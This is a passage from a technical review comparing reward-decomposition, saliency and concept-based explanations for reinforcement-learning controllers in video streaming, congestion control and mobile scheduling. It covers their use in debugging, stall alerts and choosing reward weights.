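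| Rank priorities | Does it care more about stalling or picture quality? | The weights and sizes of the reward components |
| Compare controllers | Which of two controllers should go live? | Their behaviour where they differ |
| Find a fault | Does it expect stalls that no longer happen? | The gap between its estimates and reality |

Reward bars helped participants most with ranking the controller's priorities, because the bars show something close to the answer. Predicting an action is harder because participants must work out how the controller would weigh rewards in a situation for which they have no bars. Saliency maps have a similar limitation, since a map for one state does not show how the controller will react in another.

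People may not need either kind of explanation to compare controllers. Narayanan and colleagues cite an experiment by Amitai and Amir in which participants picked the better of two controllers more often when they saw where the two acted differently than when they saw a separate summary of each.

Saliency maps can also help people find faults. Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Greydanus and colleagues added the decisive feature to the Atari screen, and the maps helped non-experts see that the controller was relying on the wrong thing. Reward bars exposed a different kind of fault, in a controller's estimates. An operator who doesn't yet know which kind to look for may need both explanations.

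Two studies from 2026 add little to the comparison between rewards and saliency maps. In *ReShap*, 50 participants worked out which action a decision tree would choose in Ms. Pac-Man. The tree's conditions used unnamed features, as in "feature 13 is at most 0.81", and participants could follow them to the right action without understanding anything about the game. The study also tested only one kind of explanation.

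Zhang and colleagues asked eight experienced strategy-game players to predict what would happen a few steps later. All eight answers were correct when the players had causal graphs, but four of eight were correct when they had Shapley values for the features and could look back at earlier states. If the four errors had been spread at random over the sixteen answers, all four would have fallen in the Shapley condition about one time in 26. The result is suggestive, but the researchers call the study exploratory, and it included no forecasts of rewards.

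Reward difference explanations are meant to show why a controller chose one action rather than another, but none of these studies asked participants that question and scored their answers. Most participants were laypeople and most tasks were games. None of the studies tested network operators, who already know what stalling and throughput are and might find labelled return components easier to use than laypeople do. But operators would also face harder cases than those in these experiments, such as two bitrates whose predicted returns differ by 1 per cent and a forecast that may be wrong.

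## How do the two kinds of explanation help with debugging, monitoring and reward design?

Outside user studies, several research teams have tried explanations on trained controllers to find faults or predict stalls. Most of these trials are single cases chosen by the people who designed the explanation method. They show what an engineer can find with an explanation, but seldom whether the engineer would have found it without one.

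### A lander that follows its shaping rewards

Juozapaitis and colleagues looked for faults in Lunar Lander, a standard test in which a controller lands a small rocket by firing one of three engines or none. A safe landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100. Because both come only at the end, the game also gives *shaping rewards* at every step to guide learning. These depend on the rocket's angle, its speed, its distance from the landing pad and whether its legs touch the ground. Using fuel also loses points.

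The researchers split the reward into these parts and trained neural versions of drQ and drSARSA, both of which learned to land safely. They then asked why the drQ controller fired its main engine near the pad instead of doing nothing. The minimal sufficient explanation contained the shaping rewards for speed and distance. The crash penalty hardly affected the decision, although the researchers had expected it to matter most so close to the ground. The same was generally true at other moments in the flight.

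This may be harmless, because a rocket that slows down as it approaches the pad also avoids crashing. It becomes a fault if the two goals conflict, for example if hovering near the pad earns as much reward as landing on it. An engineer could test for this by reducing the shaping rewards and retraining. They would probably not have noticed the possible problem from feature attribution, since height and speed matter for both goals.

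The HRA controller, whose components each assume a different next action, learned to crash. Just before one crash, it did nothing instead of firing an engine. The reward difference explanation showed that it predicted doing nothing would save fuel and avoid penalties for speed and tilting.

HRA's components also revealed a fault in the training software. The estimates for some penalties, such as the one for speed, were large and positive, but a sum of negative rewards cannot be positive. The researchers traced this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network's parameters. Early in training, its adaptive step sizes pushed some estimates slightly above zero. Training then used these estimates as targets for other estimates, so the error grew. The total Q-value would have hidden the error because it can be positive or negative.

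An engineer can apply the same check to a streaming controller, where a positive stalling component is always wrong. The check misses errors that don't change the sign, such as a stalling forecast that is far too small.

### Finding a missing input through the returns

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) studied Lunar Lander with a different algorithm and continuous engine power. Over ten training runs, the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed again had a large influence throughout. The predicted crash penalty again wrongly rose above zero at times. Forcing it to stay negative made the predictions easier to interpret but did not affect how well the controller learned.

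The researchers also compared each predicted component with the return that followed. For the landing bonus, the two matched until shortly after touchdown, when the prediction stopped rising. The simulator gives the bonus many steps after touchdown, and the controller's inputs stay constant in between, so the network could not predict how soon the bonus would come. The researchers added an input that measures how long the rocket has been still, and the predictions improved.

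In this case, the returns revealed that an input was missing. Feature attribution could not have identified the missing input directly, because it only scores inputs the controller already has. A streaming engineer could make the same comparison by checking whether forecasts of stalling are much less accurate on trains than at home. If they are, the controller may need an input that distinguishes the two settings.

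MacGlashan and colleagues also point out that a large component can have little influence on a decision. If every bitrate has a quality component of about 16, quality does not help to choose between them. For continuous actions, they measure the influence of component c by removing it from the total and calculating how much the direction of improvement changes:

I_c = λ ‖∇_a Q − ∇_a Q_{¬c}‖

Here Q_{¬c} is the total without component c, λ is a step size, and the gradients measure how each total changes with the action. The two totals differ only by Q_c, so the formula simplifies to λ‖∇_a Q_c‖. For Aurora, this measures how steeply the throughput, latency or loss component changes as the controller adjusts its sending rate.

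The researchers caution that such components are less informative about a controller's decisions if the controller learned from the returns it received instead of from a network that predicts Q-values. This applies to the streaming and congestion controllers that CrystalBox explains.

### Choosing the weight on stalling

Designers usually set reward weights by trial and error. Patel and colleagues used CrystalBox to guide this process for a streaming controller that lowered the bitrate even in apparently good conditions. Their procedure has four steps:

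1. Collect the states in which conditions look good but the controller lowers the bitrate.
2. Predict the return components for lowering the bitrate and for keeping the last one.
3. Find the component with the largest absolute difference between the two actions, and call it dominant.
4. Count how often each component is dominant. If one dominates too often, reduce its weight and train again.

With a stalling weight of 100, the stalling component dominated. With weights of 25 and 10, the controller lowered the bitrate in fewer of these states, and the stalling component dominated less often. All three weights are higher than any of Pensieve's, although the scale for quality may differ.

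By definition, how much a reward component dominates depends partly on its weight. As an invented example, suppose that lowering the bitrate would prevent 0.05 seconds of expected stalling over the next five chunks, but would reduce the expected reward by 1.3 points for lower quality and 0.5 points for the change in bitrate.

| Weight | Stalling | Quality | Change in quality | Total | Largest difference |
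|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +5.00 | −1.30 | −0.50 | +3.20 | Stalling |
| 25 | +1.25 | −1.30 | −0.50 | −0.55 | Quality |
| 10 | +0.50 | −1.30 | −0.50 | −1.30 | Quality |

The forecast is 0.05 seconds of stalling in every row. Stalling stops being dominant once its weight falls below 26, even though the network and the controller's expectations have not changed. Lowering the weight from 100 to 10 therefore reduces the dominance of stalling through arithmetic alone, and the reduction does not show that 10 is the better weight. An engineer can remove this effect by dividing the stalling component by its weight and comparing the results in seconds.

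Taking the absolute difference can also make a component count as dominant when it doesn't explain the choice. In the last two rows, quality has the largest difference, but it favours keeping the bitrate. If the controller lowered the bitrate anyway, quality would still count as dominant. Counting only differences that favour the chosen action would avoid this.

The procedure also takes a lot of computation, since each new weight requires a new controller, new rollouts and a new predictor. Training is partly random, so an engineer would need several controllers per weight to separate the effect of the weight from random variation.

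Patel and colleagues counted bitrate drops and their dominant components, but did not report whether viewers had a better experience. Some of the drops at a weight of 100 may have prevented stalls that occurred with the lower-weight controllers. Comparing the controllers' rewards would not show whether they did, because the definition of the reward changes with the weight. An engineer would have to run all three controllers on the same held-out traces and compare the seconds of stalling and the picture quality. Deciding how much stalling is acceptable for a sharper picture would still require evidence about viewers, such as their ratings.

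MacGlashan and colleagues did measure the effect of changing a reward weight, while training a simulated two-legged robot to cross obstacles. An untrained robot almost always falls, so the penalty for falling can teach it to stand still. Early in training, this penalty influenced decisions far more than the reward for moving forward. They therefore started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1. Over ten runs, this made the robot walk significantly farther early in training. The standard settings also produced good walkers eventually, so the explanation saved time in this case.

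Some controllers take the weights on their objectives as an input, so one controller can serve several preferences. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) investigate which behaviours are responsible for such a controller's trade-offs. They sort short stretches of its behaviour into groups, then train copies of the controller, each with one group left out. For a simulated running robot with equal weights on speed and saving energy, one group consisted of short, slow hops. Leaving it out raised the return for speed by 34 per cent and lowered the return for energy by 15 per cent. But the method needs a new copy for every group, and the copies do not always perform like the original.

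### Alerts before performance drops

CrystalBox can also warn operators about problems. Patel and colleagues set a threshold for each return component and trigger an alert when the forecast falls below it.

| Environment | Component | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming | Quality | 0.55 |
| Streaming | Change in quality | −0.1 |
| Streaming | Stalling | −0.25 |
| Congestion control | Throughput | 0.3 |
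| Congestion control | Latency | −0.075 |
| Congestion control | Loss | −0.1 |

With Pensieve's weight, a stalling return of −0.25 would mean a freeze of only 0.06 seconds. The thresholds therefore probably apply to scaled returns, so an operator could not copy them to another system. Patel and colleagues suggest setting the thresholds according to risk and cost.

To test the alerts, they ran the controllers on held-out traces and checked whether the actual return crossed the threshold. *Recall* is the share of real events that triggered an alert. The *false-positive rate* is the share of event-free cases that triggered an alert.

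For the actions the streaming controller took, CrystalBox had high recall and few false alarms for both quality drops and long stalls. The sampling methods, which simulate possible futures from training traces, missed every long stall. They were better at detecting large changes in quality, but raised more false alarms. Patel and colleagues report similar results for congestion control.

Sampling probably misses stalls because most training traces are fast, so its averages rarely cross a threshold for long stalls.

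The results for counterfactual actions were more mixed. In streaming, CrystalBox again detected far more quality drops and stalls than sampling did, but its false-positive rate was about 5 per cent higher. In congestion control, it detected low throughput and high latency well but raised many false alarms about packet loss. An operator who uses these alerts to decide whether to override the controller might therefore reject a good sending rate.

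Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if the event is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 forecasts precede a long stall, and the system raises an alert for 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. It would raise 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of its alerts would be correct. An operator therefore needs to know how common the event is before setting a threshold.

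An alert based on an average can also miss a rare but serious stall. If the threshold is half a second of expected stalling, a 10 per cent chance of a one-second freeze won't trigger an alert, because it averages only 0.1 seconds.

The published comparison includes only CrystalBox and the two sampling methods, not a simple rule such as an alert whenever the buffer holds less than five seconds of video. Such a rule needs no training, so it would be a useful minimum standard. Patel and colleagues also did not test whether acting on the alerts prevents stalls.

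### Explaining decisions by concepts

An alert about a stall does not show what the controller has noticed, and scores for 25 separate inputs can be hard to interpret. Agua, whose designers include all three designers of CrystalBox, explains choices by concepts such as "rapidly depleting buffer". A concept can combine several inputs over several chunks. Agua has 16 concepts for streaming, 8 for congestion control and 10 for detecting attacks that flood a server with traffic. Building an explainer takes five steps:

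1. A language model reads a survey of the field and proposes concepts. An operator edits the list and removes overlapping ones.
2. The language model describes each recorded state in words.
3. A text-embedding model turns descriptions and concepts into lists of numbers. Comparing them gives a low, medium or high similarity between each state and each concept.
4. A small network learns to predict these similarities from the controller's own embedding of the state.
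5. A linear formula learns to predict the controller's output from the similarities.

Each concept's contribution to the output is then its weight in the formula multiplied by its predicted similarity. Agua no longer uses the language model at this stage, so one wrong description does not directly produce a wrong explanation.

In one example, an operator wanted to know why a streaming controller had picked a low bitrate even though the buffer was recovering. Agua attributed the choice mainly to "extreme network degradation". The inputs were consistent with this, because the download time per chunk had risen from one second to three and then fallen only to two. For medium quality, Agua showed that the controller gave more weight to throughput concepts than to buffer concepts.

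Across the three systems, Agua matched the controllers' outputs 93 to 99 per cent of the time. Like the figures for Metis and Trustee, this measures only how closely Agua imitates the controllers.

Patel, Han and colleagues also used Agua to debug Aurora, the congestion controller, whose throughput kept rising and falling on a stable link. They explained its decisions over time and found that it reduced its sending rate whenever "rapidly increasing latency" became the main concept. They concluded that it had too little information about latency, so they added average latency as an input and extended the history from 10 to 15 intervals. They also lowered the learning rate and encouraged more exploration. The new controller's throughput stayed close to the link's capacity.

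The researchers made all these changes at once, so it is unclear which one solved the problem. The concept may also have described a real increase in latency. A controller that sends too fast fills the queue on the link, which raises latency and makes the controller slow down again. Patel, Han and colleagues acknowledge that Agua does not capture this loop between controller and network, and recommend combining Agua with forecasts of future returns. Forecasts for a higher and a lower sending rate could show whether the controller was about to cause the next rise in latency.

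In another case, they used concepts to choose training data. They retrained the streaming controller only on traces with conditions that were, according to Agua, more common in Puffer's 2024 traffic than in 2021. This controller achieved a higher average viewing quality than one retrained on all the new traces, which did not catch up even after 10 million training steps. Its viewing quality was also higher on slow traces alone.

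The evaluation lacks a comparison with a controller retrained on a random selection of traces of the same size, or on traces chosen by *Plume*. Controllers learn more easily from a narrower range of traces, so part of the gain may not depend on the concepts.

### Do the concepts cover what the controller knows?

Agua can use only the concepts on its list. In 2026, Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst, in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*, tested whether the three published lists were complete. They represented each recorded state and each concept as a vector, projected the states onto the space spanned by the concepts, and calculated how much of the variance remained:

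κ = variance after projection / total variance

The concepts covered 13 per cent of the variance for streaming, 9 per cent for congestion control and 13 per cent for attack detection. A complete list would cover 100 per cent.

Each vector has 3096 dimensions, so eight random directions would cover about 0.26 per cent of the variance on average. The eight congestion concepts cover over 30 times as much, which makes these figures less alarming. The vectors have the same number of dimensions in all three systems, although the controllers are different networks, so the measurements may describe the text embeddings that Agua learns from rather than the controllers' own activations.

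Niedermayer and colleagues also calculated a second score, which ignores the directions in which the states vary least. It is the largest share of variance, taken from the main directions, that the concepts still cover almost completely. They call the score for congestion control, 76 per cent, substantial, and the scores for the other two systems, between 58 and 64 per cent, moderate. Their text and graph are inconsistent about which of those two systems scored higher.

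The second score is a poor measure of the concepts' quality. If an engineer keeps only eight directions, almost any eight different concept vectors, even random ones, will span all of them. The score therefore depends mostly on the number of concepts and how much of the variance lies in that many main directions.

Variance is also a poor guide to decisions because, as Niedermayer and colleagues acknowledge, a feature that varies little may still be decisive. In streaming, an example might be the rare moment when the buffer is almost empty. The critique shows that high fidelity does not guarantee a complete list of concepts, but it does not identify one that Agua missed. An engineer could look for one by examining the states where Agua and the controller disagree.

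### Faults in a scheduler's reward and a forecaster's inputs

Jabbari and colleagues designed SIA for controllers that receive forecasts. It turns each measurement into a short description, such as "throughput has increased, is high, and is likely to drop". For every measurement, it records how often each description led to each action and what the average reward was. SIA resembles the group's earlier tool, described in *SYMBXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025). That tool raised the median total reward by 12 per cent by replacing some of a controller's actions.

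One of SIA's test cases was a controller that decides which of seven users a mobile base station serves. Half of its reward was for the amount of data sent, and the other half was for fairness, measured by Jain's index:

J = (Σ x_i)² / (n Σ x_i²)

Here x_i is the data that user i has received so far, and n is the number of users. The index is 1 if all users have received the same amount. If two users have received 10 units each and one of them receives 10 more, the index falls from 1 to 0.9. If they had received 1000 units each, the same 10 units would lower it only to 0.99998. Once users have received a lot of data, no single decision noticeably changes the fairness half of the reward.

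In SIA's records, the average reward was 0.73 when the controller gave all the resources to the group of users with the best connections, and 0.80 when it gave them only 85 per cent. This is odd because serving several groups at once causes interference. Several groups were present in only 17 per cent of steps, but in 72 per cent of those the controller took resources away from the best-connected group. Jabbari and colleagues attribute this to the fairness index, which no longer responded to single decisions, so the controller favoured short-term throughput despite the interference.

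The two averages come from different situations, so they don't show what the other allocation would have earned. Comparing the return components for both allocations in the same state would show this. It would also reveal the fault in the index, because the fairness component would be almost identical for every action.

Jabbari and colleagues let SIA replace an action if another one had earned at least 3 per cent more on average in a similar situation. This raised the scheduler's reward by 12 per cent, but they measured the gain with the same flawed reward. They did not report correcting that reward and training again. In a different task, dividing mobile network capacity among types of traffic, the replacements raised the total reward by about 25 per cent.

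SIA also found a fault in the inputs of a modified Pensieve that received bandwidth forecasts. The controller received eight bandwidth values (three past, one current and four future) and eight throughput values (seven past and one current), so the same position in the two lists referred to different times.

To see which values mattered, the researchers calculated the *mutual information* between each input and the chosen bitrate, which is zero if the two are statistically independent and increases the more you can infer about one from the other. It was highest for bandwidth one and two steps ahead, but for throughput the peak had moved to two steps in the past. They concluded that the controller had learned to focus on certain positions in the list, which led it to focus on the wrong times.

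They then gave bandwidth, throughput and download delay the same structure, with seven past values, one current value and four forecasts.

| Controller | Bitrate compared with no forecasts | Reward compared with no forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth forecasts, misaligned | +1.8% | +1.7% |
| Redesigned | +9.0% | +3.4% |

The redesign also changed the forecasting model and added forecasts of throughput and delay, so alignment may account for only part of the gain. Testing the old forecasts in the new arrangement would isolate the effect of alignment.

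The reward rose much less than the bitrate. If quality in the reward is proportional to bitrate, as in the simplest version of Pensieve, the penalties for stalling and for changing bitrate must have grown. Return components would show which penalty grew, but mutual information would not.

SIA is fast enough to show an operator which measurement a controller is reacting to while the system runs. It takes 0.65 milliseconds per explanation, compared with 141 for SHAP and 159 for LIME. CrystalBox's alerts are more useful if the operator wants to know whether a stall is coming.

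### Choosing where to start

Input-based explanations are better for finding faults in what the controller observes, such as misaligned forecasts or a broken sensor. Return components are better for finding errors in learned estimates and faults in the reward function, such as an excessive stalling penalty. The uses overlap, however, as MacGlashan and colleagues found a missing input by examining the returns, and SIA's records of average rewards pointed to a fault in the reward function.

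Software can help choose the type of explanation if the operator already has a clear question. In *TalkToAgent*, a language model assigned 90 sample questions to types of explanation, such as feature importance or expected outcomes. The best model, given a few examples in its instructions, was right 97.5 per cent of the time. But the researchers had produced the questions to fit these types, whereas an operator often begins with a symptom, such as unsteady throughput, that could have several causes.

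| Symptom | Where to start | How to test the suspected cause |
|---|---|---|
| Quality drops in good conditions | Return components for lowering and keeping the bitrate, with stalling in seconds | Retrain with another weight and compare stalling and quality on the same traces |
| A penalty has a positive forecast | Individual return components during training | Limit the forecast to negative values or change the optimiser |
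| The controller seems to react to the wrong measurement | Feature attribution or SIA | Change that input and run the controller again |
| Forecasts fail in one kind of situation | Predicted and actual returns in that situation | Add an input that identifies the situation |
| Throughput swings on a stable link | Agua's concepts over time, then return components for different sending rates | Change one input or training setting at a time |
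| Performance falls as traffic changes | Agua's concepts in old and new traffic | Retrain on the affected traces and on a random selection of the same size |
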